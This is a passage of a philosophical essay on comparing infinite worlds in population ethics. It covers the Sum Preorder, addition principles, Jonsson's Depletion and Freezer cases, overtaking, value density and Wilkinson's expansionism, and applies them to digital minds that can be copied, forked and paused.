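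Goodman and Lederman note that Quasi-Independence follows from two principles about lotteries. Under one of them, two lotteries are equally good if every mind has the same expected welfare in both. A coin toss between the two unequal outcomes would then be as good as level 5 for both minds, although the toss is certain to leave one of them at 0. Goodman and Lederman accept that their axiom rules out egalitarian views of this kind, but consider it a natural starting point. They leave open whether an egalitarian ranking could be the largest under different axioms.

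An example from Askell shows that the Sum Preorder faces the same objection even without Quasi-Independence. In one case, a mind at level 0 gains a unit and a mind at level 100 loses one. In another, a mind at level 50 gains a unit and a mind at level 51 loses one. The differences are the same in both cases and sum to zero, so both changes are neutral under the Sum Preorder. But the first change reduces inequality, while the second only exchanges two minds' levels.

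### Worlds with infinitely many welfare levels

The main theorem fails if a world can contain infinitely many different levels. Suppose every odd-numbered mind gains one unit, while the even-numbered minds lose 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. These losses shrink towards zero, but their total is infinite, so the Sum Preorder does not rank the two worlds.

Goodman and Lederman describe a larger ranking on which this change is an improvement and which still satisfies all three axioms. It also counts a change as an improvement when infinitely many minds gain more than some fixed amount and, for any positive amount, however small, only finitely many lose more than that. In the example, infinitely many minds gain more than half a unit, while only nine lose more than a tenth of a unit. The Sum Preorder is therefore not the largest such ranking for these worlds, and Goodman and Lederman leave open whether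 a largest one exists.

Lauwers and Vallentyne seemed to have already justified the Sum Preorder for all worlds with the same population. Goodman and Lederman cite this result as Theorem 5 (it is Theorem 6 in the preprint). Lauwers and Vallentyne added a principle about *restricted transfers*, which move welfare from a mind above zero to a mind below zero without taking either past zero. Under the principle, if U is better than V, it is still better after any number of these transfers, even infinitely many.

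Goodman and Lederman found a counterexample. Suppose infinitely many minds are at level 2 and infinitely many others are at −2. This world is better than a second world where the first group is at level 1, since nobody is worse off. If each mind at level 2 then transfers two units to a different mind at −2, everyone ends up at 0. The principle implies that the resulting world is still better than the second world. But the Sum Preorder doesn't rank these two worlds, because the second has infinitely many minds at 1 and infinitely many at −2.

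The theorem holds if we apply the principle only to comparisons with a world of zeros. Under this corrected principle, a world that is better than the world of zeros remains better than it after any number of restricted transfers. Lauwers and Vallentyne's original proof then establishes the theorem. Suppose a world with infinite total gains and infinite total losses were better than the world of zeros. We could then use transfers to cancel everything except one mind's loss. The resulting world would be better than the world of zeros by the corrected principle, but worse by Sum.

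The corrected theorem shows that the Sum Preorder is the only ranking that satisfies this principle along with transitivity, Sum, Loose Pareto and Zero Independence, even when there are infinitely many levels. But Goodman and Lederman think the corrected principle simply restates the idea behind the Sum Preorder, and they don't see how to motivate it independently. Askell also thinks transfer principles lack independent support. She adds that they give the zero level a special role, although Zero Independence treats it as irrelevant. The example with shrinking losses is another reason to doubt the corrected principle, which would prevent us from calling that change an improvement.

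### Should we accept the gaps?

High and Low are a difficult test for the Sum Preorder because which one comes out ahead depends on how we group the minds. The infinitely many odd-numbered minds get two units each in High, and the infinitely many even-numbered minds get one unit each in Low. If we pair each odd-numbered mind with the next even-numbered one, High is ahead by one unit in every pair. But we could also group each odd-numbered mind with three even-numbered ones, without leaving anyone out or using anyone twice, and then Low is ahead by one unit in every group. If the minds have no natural order, nothing about them makes the first grouping more appropriate than the second.

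Askell gives another reason why incomparability may be less strange than it seems. If infinitely many minds at level 1 trade places with infinitely many at level 0, the new world seems equally good, because the number of minds at each level is the same. But those numbers can also stay the same when some minds gain and nobody loses, as in the engineer's case.

Replying to Askell on the blog *Marginal Revolution*, one writer called incomparability in an infinite universe "the friend of comparability in the world we live in". The writer suggested that if all our options are incomparable in the infinite case, the possibility that the universe is finite can settle what we should do. This suggestion doesn't fit the Sum Preorder very well, since the Sum Preorder compares many infinite worlds. It also assumes that we can leave incomparable outcomes out of the calculation, which needs a separate argument.

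The main objection is that so many pairs of worlds can't be compared. *On infinite ethics* lists being "silent about tons of choices" among the common problems with proposals in this area. For example, suppose we toss a separate coin for each mind in each world to decide whether it lives at level 0 or 1. The two worlds are comparable only if finitely many minds do better in one of them. Askell compares this to two people tossing coins against each other forever and one of them winning only finitely many rounds, which has probability zero.

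The sizes of the gains and losses don't settle the comparison either. Suppose infinitely many minds rise from level 0 to level 1, while infinitely many others fall from 0 to −1,000. The Sum Preorder doesn't rank the new outcome as worse, although it would if only finitely many minds had gained. This seems to me the most troubling result, because it makes no difference to the ranking that the losses are so much larger than the gains.

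On the other hand, the rule can compare all of an agent's options if the same minds exist whatever the agent does and the choice affects only finitely many of them, because the differences then have a finite sum. The engineer therefore gets an answer as long as the effects of her choice eventually stop. If they continue forever, helping some minds and harming others, she may not get one.

We could fill the gaps by weakening impartiality to Finite Anonymity. This allows some complete rankings that leave almost no ties, as *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams* (2025) also proves, and those rankings could put High above Low. *Evaluating the Infinite* also keeps Strong Pareto and lets infinite rearrangements change a world's value. These approaches give more answers, but some depend on which minds occupy which places in the arrangement, even when the pattern of gains and losses is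 the same.

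## What if the two worlds contain different minds?

Strong Pareto and the Sum Preorder, which adds up what each mind gains or loses, apply only when the same minds exist in both worlds. But if one world has more minds than the other, their populations must differ. To say that more minds make a better world, we need a principle for minds that exist in only one of the worlds.

### Counting an absent mind as zero

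The simplest approach is to give each mind a level of 0 in any world where it doesn't exist. The philosopher Frank Arntzenius uses this idea in his *Weak People Criterion*. In Askell's formulation, we include everyone who exists in either world and compare the worlds by the Sum Preorder.

We can now compare the full world, where minds 1, 2, 3 and so on all live at level 1, with three smaller worlds.

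| World compared with the full world | Total by which the full world is ahead | Total by which it is behind | Better world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind 1 missing | 1 | 0 | Full world |
| Only even-numbered minds | Infinite | 0 | Full world |
| Only even-numbered minds, plus Zoe at level 1 | Infinite | 1 | Full world |

The full population matches each of the other three one to one, but the criterion still ranks the full world first in each comparison. It also works for the world with Zoe, where we couldn't use the adding claim because she doesn't exist in the full world.

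Askell reaches the same criterion from principles about adding lives. In plain words, her three principles are:

- **Benevolent Addition:** adding minds with good lives makes a world better if nobody already there becomes worse off.
- **Malevolent Addition:** adding minds with bad lives makes a world worse if nobody already there becomes better off.
- **Neutral Addition:** adding minds with neutral lives leaves a world exactly as good.

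Neutral Addition is the most useful of these, because with Strong Pareto and transitivity it implies the other two. If we add mind 1 at level 0 to the world without it, Neutral Addition implies that the resulting world is exactly as good as the original. If we then raise mind 1 to level 1, we get the full world, which is better by Strong Pareto. So the full world is better than the world without mind 1.

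### Does a mind that never exists have a welfare level?

A critic can object that level 0 describes a neutral life, while a mind that never exists has no life at all. If existing at level 1 were better for mind 1 than never existing, then never existing would be worse for mind 1. But in a world without mind 1, there is nobody for whom never existing could be worse.

Askell takes no side in this dispute. Her principles can hold despite the objection because they are about how good a world is, not what is good for the missing mind. Someone could believe that nobody misses out when mind 1 doesn't exist and still think the full world contains something good that the other world lacks.

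But Askell acknowledges that many people would reject Benevolent Addition too, because they don't think having a happy child is better than having no child. The principle can also help generate the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives.

These critics need another way to treat the extra minds. They might say that adding or removing a good life leaves the world exactly as good if everyone else is unaffected. Suppose everyone is at level 5. We delete mind 1, then create it again at level 6. On this view, the final world is exactly as good as the original. But mind 1 is better off and nobody is worse off, so by Strong Pareto the final world is better. In *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles*, Sakamoto (2024) proves a version of this result for finite populations.

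Another option is to ignore anyone who exists in only one of the two worlds and let the others decide. Sakamoto describes an example from the philosopher Larry Temkin that shows what goes wrong:

| World | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 1 | Absent |
| Green | 1 | Absent | 2 |
| Blue | Absent | 2 | 1 |

Only Ada exists in both Red and Green, and she is better off in Red. Only Cleo exists in both Green and Blue, and she is better off in Green. Only Ben exists in both Blue and Red, and he is better off in Blue. So Red is better than Green, Green is better than Blue, and Blue is better than Red. If we assign zero welfare to anyone who doesn't exist in a world, each world has a total welfare of 3 and the cycle disappears.

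Sakamoto shows that requiring near-unanimity doesn't prevent cycles. Suppose we rank one world above another only if everyone except one person gains, and that person is absent from at least one of the worlds. With three people, these six worlds still form a cycle (a dash marks an absence): (5, 3, 1), (4, 2, –), (3, 1, 5), (2, –, 4), (1, 5, 3) and (–, 4, 2). Each is better than the next, and the last is better than the first.

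The critic could consistently refuse to rank any two worlds with different populations. But then the full world isn't better than the world without mind 1, and there is never a reason of this kind to create a happy digital mind or to avoid creating a miserable one.

We could also fill the gap with a level other than zero. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) considers average utilitarians who can affect only a finite part of an infinite world. They should count an extra life as good only if its level is above the average of the background population. If that average is 5, adding a mind at level 1 counts as a loss of 4. In the full world the average is 1, so adding or removing a mind at level 1 makes no difference, and the full world ties with the world without mind 1. But the tie comes from caring about the average, not from the one-to-one matching. It also requires an average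 for an infinite population, which is hard to define when infinitely many minds are at each of two levels and have no natural order.

### Populations with no members in common

The Weak People Criterion works well when one population contains the other. When two infinite populations share no members, it often gives no verdict, and Askell argues that in many of these cases no correct verdict exists.

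Suppose two worlds, North and South, have entirely different inhabitants. Each has infinitely many minds at level 1, infinitely many at level 2 and no others. Askell thinks these worlds are incomparable, though they may seem equally good. To see why, suppose Ada lives at level 1 in North and Ben lives at level 2 in South. We can pair Ada with Ben and every other mind in North with a mind at the same level in South. This is possible because each infinite group can still be paired one-to-one with the corresponding group in the other world after we set one member aside.

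Next, we imagine two more worlds in which every mind trades places with its partner.

| World | Other northerners | Ada | Other southerners | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1 or 2 | 1 | Absent | Absent |
| South | Absent | Absent | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| North after the trade | Absent | Absent | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| South after the trade | 1 or 2 | 2 | Absent | Absent |

Suppose North is at least as good as South.

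1. South is better than North after the trade by Strong Pareto, because the same minds exist in both and only Ben's level differs.
2. North after the trade is at least as good as South after the trade. The trade changes only who is who, and Askell assumes that this can't affect how two worlds compare.
3. South after the trade is better than North by Strong Pareto, because only Ada's level differs.
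4. By transitivity, North is better than itself, which is impossible.

So North is not at least as good as South. If we instead pair a southerner at level 1 with a northerner at level 2, the same argument shows that South is not at least as good as North. The worlds are therefore incomparable, even though they have the same number of minds at each level. The argument would fail if each world had five minds at each level, because we could not pair Ada with Ben and still give everyone else a partner at the same level.

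If we accept Neutral Addition, the result extends to worlds where everyone has the same level. Suppose two worlds share no members, and everyone in both lives at level 2. We can add infinitely many neutral lives to each world without changing its value. Both worlds then have infinitely many minds at 0 and infinitely many at 2, so they are incomparable by the same reasoning.

The Weak People Criterion may not favour a world even when everyone in it lives at a higher level than anyone in the other. In Vallentyne's example of the hundred clones, everyone in one world lives at level 2, while the other world contains all of them and their clones at level 1. The criterion favours neither world, because in the world with clones each original loses a unit and each clone gains one, so both the gains and the losses are infinite.

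Jonsson gives another reason not to go by welfare levels alone. Suppose each generation has a billion people at level 2 in one future and ten people at level 2.1 in another. Total utilitarians would be very reluctant to call the second future better, though everyone in it is better off than anyone in the first.

Askell shows that rankings based on levels can also conflict with her addition principles. One such ranking uses the midpoint between the highest and lowest levels at which infinitely many minds live. Consider three worlds:

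- In the first, infinitely many minds live at level 3.
- In the second, infinitely many different minds live at level 3 and infinitely many others at level 2.
- In the third, everyone from the first world is still at level 3, and infinitely many new minds live at level 1.

The midpoints are 3, 2.5 and 2, so this ranking puts the third world last. But the third world is the first world with good lives added, so it is better than the first by Benevolent Addition.

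### Depletion

Human choices often affect which people will exist. Derek Parfit argued that large social policies affect who meets whom and when children are conceived, so after a century or two nobody alive would have existed under a different policy. Jonsson reports that even helping someone across the street may have this effect. If so, the engineer's rescue could change who exists at all later times, and the two outcomes would differ for infinitely many minds.

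Jonsson develops one of Parfit's examples, *Depletion*, in which a society can conserve a natural resource or use it up. One person lives at a time, each for about eighty years, and the future never ends. Conservation gives welfare levels of 2, 2, 2, 2 and so on, while depletion gives 3, 3, 1, 1, 1 and so on. The two futures contain different people.

It seems obvious that the society should conserve the resource, but Strong Pareto does not apply because the two futures contain different people. Assigning zero welfare to people in the future where they don't exist doesn't help. Everyone in the conservation future then gains 2 from conservation and nearly everyone in the depletion future loses 1, but the running total depends on the order in which we count them, even if we count everyone exactly once. If we alternate between the two futures, the total grows without limit. If we count one person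 from the conservation future for every nine from the depletion future, the total eventually falls by 7 with every ten people, without limit.

Jonsson's solution is to compare *people at times*. "The person born in period 5" can refer to a particular individual, who might have been born in another period, or to whoever is born in period 5. Jonsson uses the second sense. He bases this on Parfit's No Difference View, according to which we should reason about a choice that changes who will exist as if the same people would exist either way.

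Each birth period is then a location that exists in both futures. Under conservation, the first two periods each have one unit less welfare, and every later period has one unit more. The total loss is 2 and the total gain is infinite, so conservation is better. Unlike people, birth periods also have a natural order, so Jonsson can use rules that add up welfare in that order.

His pairing avoids Vallentyne's problem because it isn't arbitrary. But he develops it only for futures where one person is born at the start of each period. He concedes that he would need a looser version if two people were born in each period, or if everyone in one of the futures were born one second earlier. This seriously limits its use for digital minds, because a data centre might start thousands in the same second and a small delay would change every starting time.

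### The Freezer

Jonsson tests his proposal on a case of Askell's. A freezer contains infinitely many fertilised eggs, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. An island has room for one person at a time, and each person lives there for eighty years. Conditions are poor in odd-numbered periods, giving level 1, and good in even-numbered periods, giving level 2. Each egg becomes the same person whenever someone incubates it. We can use the eggs in different orders:

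| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare level | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | … |
| Egg used in the original order | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | … |
| Egg used in the new order | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 9 | 6 | … |

In the new order, egg 1 moves from a poor period to a good one. The even-numbered eggs still get good periods, and the other odd-numbered eggs still get poor ones. One person gains and nobody loses, so the new order is better by Strong Pareto. But the person born in each period is exactly as well off as the person born in that period under the old order, so on Jonsson's view nothing has improved. This is possible because the good periods can be paired one to one either with the even-numbered eggs or with those eggs plus egg 1.

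The two approaches can even rank worlds in opposite ways. Suppose conditions become good only in every fourth period. Whoever is born in periods 2, 6, 10 and so on is now worse off, so the change is bad on Jonsson's view. But infinitely many periods are still good, so we can give them to egg 1 and all the even-numbered eggs, and again one person gains and nobody loses.

Jonsson takes this as a problem for Strong Pareto. He thinks it shouldn't matter who gets which period if living conditions stay the same. But his reply implies that a change can give someone a better life without making anyone worse off and still not make the world better. The same implication made full Anonymity hard to accept, and it seems unacceptable here too, even though his verdict about Depletion is attractive.

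For humans, he can add that an egg incubated centuries later might become a different person, so the two orders might not contain the same people. This reply is weaker for digital minds, because someone could save a program and start it in any period, and the starting time doesn't obviously affect which mind it is.

### Which digital mind is the same one?

The comparisons so far assume we can tell when a mind in one world is the same as a mind in another. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) use "the individuation problem" for the related question of which of a language model's processes and outputs belong to the same mind. They add that one model might host several minds, and even several kinds of mind.

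Copying makes the problem harder. *How to Count AIs* (2026) notes that someone could copy only an AI agent's weights (the numbers it learned in training), or its instructions too, or its entire conversation so far. If an agent then branches into two, it is unclear which is the original. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) raises similar questions about the moral significance of temporarily switching a system off or running several copies of it.

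These questions could affect a very large number of minds. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) discusses minds that people could mass-produce, and *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* adds that these minds could come to outnumber humans because they can be created much faster.

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks what happens when two brains are in exactly the same conscious state. He calls the view that there are two experiences *Duplication*, and the view that there is one experience with two physical bases *Unification*. In *One Self*, Zuboff (1990) defends a form of Unification and argues that one person would have both bodies.

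Bostrom gives an ethical argument for Duplication. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain. And if the universe is infinite, random processes will almost certainly produce every possible human brain state somewhere. Unification would then imply that nobody can cause or prevent any human experience, since each one exists anyway.

Unification would also change the mathematics of infinite populations. A program with a fixed amount of memory has only finitely many possible states, so if the number of steps in each life is also limited, only finitely many different lives are possible. An infinite population of such minds would contain only finitely many distinct streams of experience, and a finite collection cannot be paired one-to-one with a proper part of itself. Unification would thus remove Dedekind's puzzle in this case, but only by making almost all the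 copies irrelevant.

Even under Duplication, the number of experiences isn't always whole. Bostrom imagines splitting every wire and component of a computer lengthwise and gradually inserting insulation between the halves. There is one mind at the start and two at the end, when perfect insulation has made the halves independent computers running the same program. He argues that some of the cases between contain a fractional quantity of experience.

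Two experiences might also not be worth twice as much as one, as a commenter suggests in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*. Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026) defend a similar view in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*. They hold that two systems have the same self to the degree that their memories, beliefs and goals are similar and guide behaviour in similar ways. On this view, identical copies are separate subjects but share the same interests. If welfare depends on goals and commitments, the interests at stake don't grow in proportion to the number of copies. Deleting one copy then does little harm while the copies are still similar, and more as they diverge. If welfare depends on experience instead, Yoshizawa and Kanai accept that each copy may count separately.

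### One fork, three verdicts

Suppose there are infinitely many programs. In the Single world, each program runs once and has a life at level 2. In the Double world, each program forks at the start into two copies, which have identical lives at level 1.5. The Weak People Criterion gives different verdicts depending on what we count as one mind:

| What counts as one mind | What changes for each program in the Double world | Better world |
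|---|---|---|
| The program, with its copies' welfare added together | One mind rises from 2 to 3 | Double |
| The program, with identical lives counted once | One mind falls from 2 to 1.5 | Single |
| Each copy, one of which is the original mind | One mind falls from 2 to 1.5 and a new one appears at 1.5 | No verdict |
| Each copy, neither of which is the original mind | One mind at 2 disappears and two new ones appear at 1.5 | No verdict |

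With only a hundred programs, welfare in the Single world would total 200. In the Double world it would total 300 in every row except the one where we count identical lives once, where it would total 150. So to add up welfare in a finite population, we must decide whether copies count separately, but we don't need to know which copy is the original or whether the two copies are one mind. In an infinite population, these facts about identity can also determine whether we get a verdict at all.

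This may be why Caviola and Saad (2025) could leave the question open in *Futures with Digital Minds*, their survey of 67 experts. They asked about finite populations, and although they struggled to find a suitable criterion for telling digital minds apart, they thought most answers probably wouldn't depend on it much.

Merging raises the same problem in reverse. If the two copies of every program become one mind, we have to decide whether that mind continues both lives, one of them or neither.

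Pausing minds can also change which minds a world contains. Suppose a company pauses every mind for a night, and each has a better life after it resumes. If the same minds wake up, Strong Pareto implies that the world is better. If each pause ends one mind and starts another, infinitely many lives may become shorter while infinitely many new ones begin, and the criterion may not rank the two worlds.

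Running speed could affect welfare levels. A mind that runs twice as fast can have the same experiences in half the time. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* treats it as an open question whether the value of an experience depends on how long it lasts by the clock or how long it feels. Doubling everyone's speed could halve the value of every good life if clock time matters, but it might change nothing if felt time matters.

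### When small edits add up

*Hare on Infinite Worlds* (2016) summarises an argument by the philosopher Caspar Hare that an infinite world can be better than itself if we assume, as might seem safe, that a mind remains the same after a tiny edit.

Suppose there is a mind for every integer. Minds 0, 1, 2 and so on have welfare level 2, and the minds with negative numbers have level 1. Imagine a long series of worlds in which every mind changes a little from one world to the next, but not enough to become someone else. By the last world, each mind has the memories, character and welfare level that the mind numbered one higher had in the first. Mind −1 has risen from level 1 to level 2 and no mind's welfare has fallen, so by Strong Pareto and transitivity the last world is better than the first.

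But the last world contains the same lives as the first. If nothing beyond these features determines who a mind is, the two are the same world, and that world is better than itself. With finitely many minds, the one at the top would have no next mind to turn into, so this construction would not work.

Yoshizawa and Kanai's criterion could lead to this problem if we counted two minds as the same whenever their similarity passed a threshold. Requiring exact similarity would stop the chain, but then even a tiny edit to every mind would leave two worlds with no minds in common, and Strong Pareto could not rank them. We could instead trace each mind's history, so that an edited mind keeps its identity however much it changes. The last world could then be better than the first without being better than itself, because the two would differ in who has which life. But when a program forks, both branches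 have the same history, so this test doesn't tell us which branch is the original.

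## Can the arrangement of minds in space and time settle the comparison?

When infinitely many minds gain and infinitely many others lose, the Sum Preorder often does not rank the two outcomes, because the running total depends on the order in which we add the differences. We could avoid this by fixing one order. Minds have no natural order, but they live at particular times and places, so several proposals add up welfare from the earliest time onwards, or across a growing region of space and time.

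### Catching-up and overtaking

Suppose the same minds exist in two futures, one in each period.

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First future | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | … |
| Second future | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | … |
| Difference | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | … |
| Running total | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | … |

If uᵢ is the welfare level in period i of the first future and vᵢ the level in the second, the running total after n periods is

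Dₙ = (u₁ − v₁) + (u₂ − v₂) + … + (uₙ − vₙ).

Economists use two rules based on this total:

- **Catching-up:** the first future is at least as good as the second if there is some period N such that Dₙ ≥ 0 for every n ≥ N. It is better if the second is not also at least as good as the first.
- **Overtaking:** the first future is better if there is some N such that Dₙ > 0 for every n ≥ N. The two are equally good if Dₙ = 0 for every n ≥ N.

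Both rules rank the first future higher here, since its lead never falls below 1 and grows by 1 every three periods. The Sum Preorder can't rank the two, because the gains and losses are both infinite.

The rules differ when the lead keeps disappearing. Suppose the odd-numbered minds are at level 1 in one future and the even-numbered minds are in the other, with everyone else at 0. The odd future's lead in running total is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Catching-up favours the odd future, while overtaking does not rank the two. But if we leave out period 1, the even future keeps taking the lead, and catching-up favours it instead. It is hard to believe that one period out of infinitely many could matter this much.

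Peter Vallentyne proposed a form of overtaking in 1993 to help utilitarians compare acts whose effects never end. *Infinite utility and temporal neutrality* compares reading two books a day forever with reading one. Both readers read ℵ₀ books in total, but the faster one is ahead at the end of every day. The claim that the faster reader reads more is even easier to defend if the slower one reads only the even-numbered books, since the faster one then reads all of those and others too. But if the slower reader takes the books in order without skipping any, both eventually read every book. The faster one only reaches each book sooner, and it is less clear that this counts as reading more.

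### Natural order

Overtaking needs a first period from which to add up welfare. Bostrom imagines an immortal who has always existed, with daily welfare of …, 3, 2, 3, 2, … in one world and …, 4, 0, 4, 0, … in another. In both worlds, an infinite amount of welfare has already occurred by any date, so there are no finite running totals to compare.

Vallentyne and Kagan compare stretches of time. In Bostrom's simplified version of their rule, the first world is better if we can enlarge any bounded region until the first world has more welfare in it and still has more after any further enlargement. The first world has more welfare in every unbroken stretch of at least four days, so it is better by this rule. Their earlier test, SBI1, doesn't rank the two worlds because it allows any finite group of days, consecutive or not, and we could always add enough of the days at level 4 to give the second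 world more welfare.

The stronger rule applies only if the locations have what Vallentyne and Kagan call an *essential natural order*. They suggest that times and regions of space arguably have one, but people don't. We could list people by height or name, but Wilkinson points out that an infinite universe probably contains infinitely many people between 169 and 171 centimetres tall, so even that narrow range of heights could contain infinite welfare. A bounded region of space and time, however, can physically hold only a finite amount of most plausible kinds of value.

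An order also doesn't guarantee a verdict. Bostrom describes two worlds whose locations form one endless list from the left and another from the right, with no location where the lists meet:

- 2, 2, 2, 2, …, …, 1, 1, 1, 1
- 1, 1, 1, 1, …, …, 1, 2, 1, 1

The first world is better at infinitely many locations and worse at only one. But no bounded region around that one location reaches the left-hand list, so Vallentyne and Kagan's rule does not rank the two worlds. The Sum Preorder, which ignores order, ranks the first world higher.

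### Value density

Bostrom also considers ranking infinite worlds by *value density*, the average value per unit of space and time. We choose a point, add up the good and bad within distance r of it, and divide the net amount by the size of that region. If the result approaches the same number as r grows, whichever point we choose, that number is the world's value density. Unlike overtaking, this gives each world a number, which we could multiply by a probability.

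One limitation of density is that it is defined only if minds are spread roughly evenly on a large scale. Suppose minds fill stretches of 1, 4, 16, 64, ... sites along a line, separated by empty stretches of 2, 8, 32, ... sites. As more of the line is counted, the filled share keeps swinging between about a third and two thirds, so the density is undefined.

Like any average over infinitely many minds, density also doesn't change with finite improvements, such as the engineer's rescue. An aggregationist can't use density alone, because a large finite world can contain more good than a small one with the same density. Bostrom would have to rank every infinite world with positive density above every finite one. *Population ethics in an infinite universe* nevertheless defends rules based on a similar average, taken over growing regions of space and time.

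### A line of server sites

Suppose server sites stand at equal intervals along a line endless in both directions, with one site for each integer. In the Full line, mind k runs at site k, and everyone lives at level 1. The Half line is the same except that the odd-numbered minds never exist. Pairing mind k in the Full line with mind 2k in the Half line matches the two populations one to one, and both have cardinality ℵ₀.

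Density distinguishes them, since it is 1 mind per site in the Full line and ½ in the Half line. Now suppose we move the minds in the Full line further apart, sending mind k to site 4k, and call the result the Spread line. Nobody's life changes in any other way.

| World | Minds within 10 sites of site 0 | Within 100 sites | Within 1,000 sites | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full line | 21 | 201 | 2,001 | 1 |
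| Half line | 11 | 101 | 1,001 | ½ |
| Spread line | 5 | 51 | 501 | ¼ |

By density, the Half line is worse than the Full line but better than the Spread line, even though every mind in the Spread line has exactly the life it had in the Full line.

This also conflicts with the adding claim. The Spread line contains everyone in the Half line, at the same welfare level, plus infinitely many other minds with good lives. So density can rank a world lower after we add good lives to it, if we also move everyone further apart. This can't happen in a finite population, because adding good lives always raises its total, wherever they are.

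Moving digital minds this way might only require copying their files to other servers and deleting the originals, if the minds survive the transfer. It is hard to see why this should make an infinite future only a quarter as good.

### Expansionism, step by step

Wilkinson develops a rule that uses position but still registers small improvements. He calls it *expansionism*, and it builds on a later version of Vallentyne and Kagan's rule. The locations are positions in space and time. To compare two worlds:

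1. Match up their positions. The outcomes of any real choice have the same past, so we can identify past positions by what happened there and future positions by their distance from past ones.
2. Choose any point P as a centre.
3. Take every position within distance r of P. Distance combines space and time, with d² = Δx² + Δt², where Δx is the distance in space and Δt the difference in time.
4. Subtract the second world's value from the first's at each of these positions and add up the differences. Call the total D(r, P).
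5. Let r grow. The first world wins from P if D(r, P) eventually rises above zero and stays there.
6. Repeat this for every possible P. The first world is better if it wins from all of them.

If D(r, P) is eventually zero and stays zero from every centre, the worlds are equally good.

This rule favours the Full line over the Half line because its lead grows with the radius. It also favours the engineer's rescue if she affects only finitely many minds, since every large enough region contains all the minds she helped and so shows the same difference of two billion.

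Wilkinson's main argument for the rule uses a case called *Firing Line*. Infinitely many people stand in a line, and we must let either every second person or every fifth person be killed. In each group of ten, five people survive in the first outcome and eight in the second. Expansionism implies that the second is better. But if we apply Strong Pareto to people and assume that it doesn't matter who is who, the outcomes are incomparable, for much the same reason that the even and odd worlds are. They would still be incomparable if the choice were between killing every second person and every ninety-ninth.

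Wilkinson finds this unacceptable. He thinks a rule should compare the outcomes of any choice that someone will actually face, even if it doesn't compare all possible worlds. He therefore gives up Strong Pareto for people and keeps it for positions.

### Does the starting point matter?

Catching-up depended on which period came first. Expansionism avoids favouring any starting point by requiring the same result from all of them, but this means it sometimes can't rank two worlds. Suppose the even-numbered sites are at level 1 in one world, the odd-numbered sites are at level 1 in the other, and all remaining sites are at 0. If the region starts at site 0 and takes in one more site on each side at every step, the difference between the worlds is 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, so neither stays ahead.

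Wilkinson's revised rule also considers how large each lead is and how long it lasts. If we draw a graph of D(r, P) against r, the area under it up to radius R is

A(R, P) = ∫₀ᴿ D(r, P) dr.

Area below the axis counts as negative. The first world is better if A goes to +∞ from every centre, and the worlds are equally good if A always stays within some finite bounds. In the even and odd example, the positive and negative areas keep cancelling, so the worlds are equally good.

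Under the revised rule, delaying a series of good events can also make the world worse. Wilkinson imagines a queen who must choose between two dates, half a year apart, for an annual festival that will continue forever. If she chooses the later date, the world is one festival behind for half of every year, so the area goes to −∞ and the world is worse, even if the wait would make the first festival slightly better. Wilkinson admits that this verdict may be counterintuitive. He defends it by arguing that a delay of a whole year would leave festivals at all the same positions except the first, which amounts to removing one festival.

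Delaying every festival by a year applies Dedekind's matching of n with n + 1 to times. If the festivals were good digital lives, the delay would leave the first position in time empty, but every mind could still have the same life. Someone who cares more about minds than about positions could reasonably deny that the delay had removed anything.

Wilkinson's calculations don't support his claim that his revision also handles two harder cases. In one, a family celebrates Christmas at the same address every year forever and considers moving a distance d away. He says that the old and new celebrations produce leads with a finite total length, so the move is neutral. But if we start from the old house, the region reaches the celebration there before the one at the new address, by about d²/2t in year t. These gaps shrink in proportion to 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, so their total is infinite. Staying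 therefore comes out better when we start from the old house, and by the same reasoning moving comes out better when we start from the new one. Because the result depends on the starting point, the rule doesn't rank the two options.

The other case concerns acts with endless unpredictable effects. Rita can finish a paper that will save several lives or watch television, and her choice will randomly change who exists and how well they live forever after. The difference between the outcomes behaves like a random walk, a total that goes up or down by chance at each step. It keeps returning to zero, so with probability 1 Wilkinson's first rule does not rank the outcomes.

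He argues that the revised rule gives a verdict because the chance of finding the area within any fixed bounds shrinks to zero. But the area can still keep changing sign. Suppose the random differences are independent and limited in size, and we check the area at distances that are each vastly greater than the last. The changes since the previous check far outweigh everything before it, so the area is about equally likely to be positive or negative each time. It therefore keeps swinging between huge positive and huge negative values, and the revised rule gives no verdict either.

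This considerably weakens the case for expansionism. Expansionism still gives the attractive verdict in Firing Line, where the pattern is regular. But if ordinary acts have endless random effects, as Wilkinson suggests, his rule fails the requirement that led him to give up Strong Pareto for people.

### Should mere position matter?

Bostrom objects that classical utilitarians never meant to give position any moral weight of its own. They held that everybody counts for one and nobody for more than one, regardless of characteristics such as birthplace. He imagines Hilbert's hotel with happy guests in two of every three rooms. The guests can swap rooms until only one room in three has a happy guest, without anyone leaving or anyone's welfare changing. On a view that uses the order of the rooms, the swap makes the world worse. Bostrom allows that this might be a fairly minor concession for some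 aggregative theories, which could still add up welfare as usual in finite worlds.

Wilkinson replies that his rule is impartial in the way that matters. It satisfies Finite Anonymity, so distant strangers count as much as neighbours, which they wouldn't if we discounted welfare by distance.

He adds that impartiality requires indifference between two groups of beneficiaries only when the groups are the same size. If we measured size by cardinality, this requirement would lead to full Anonymity, which conflicts with Pareto. We could instead measure size by density, so that happy guests in two-thirds of the rooms would count as a larger group than happy guests in one-third.

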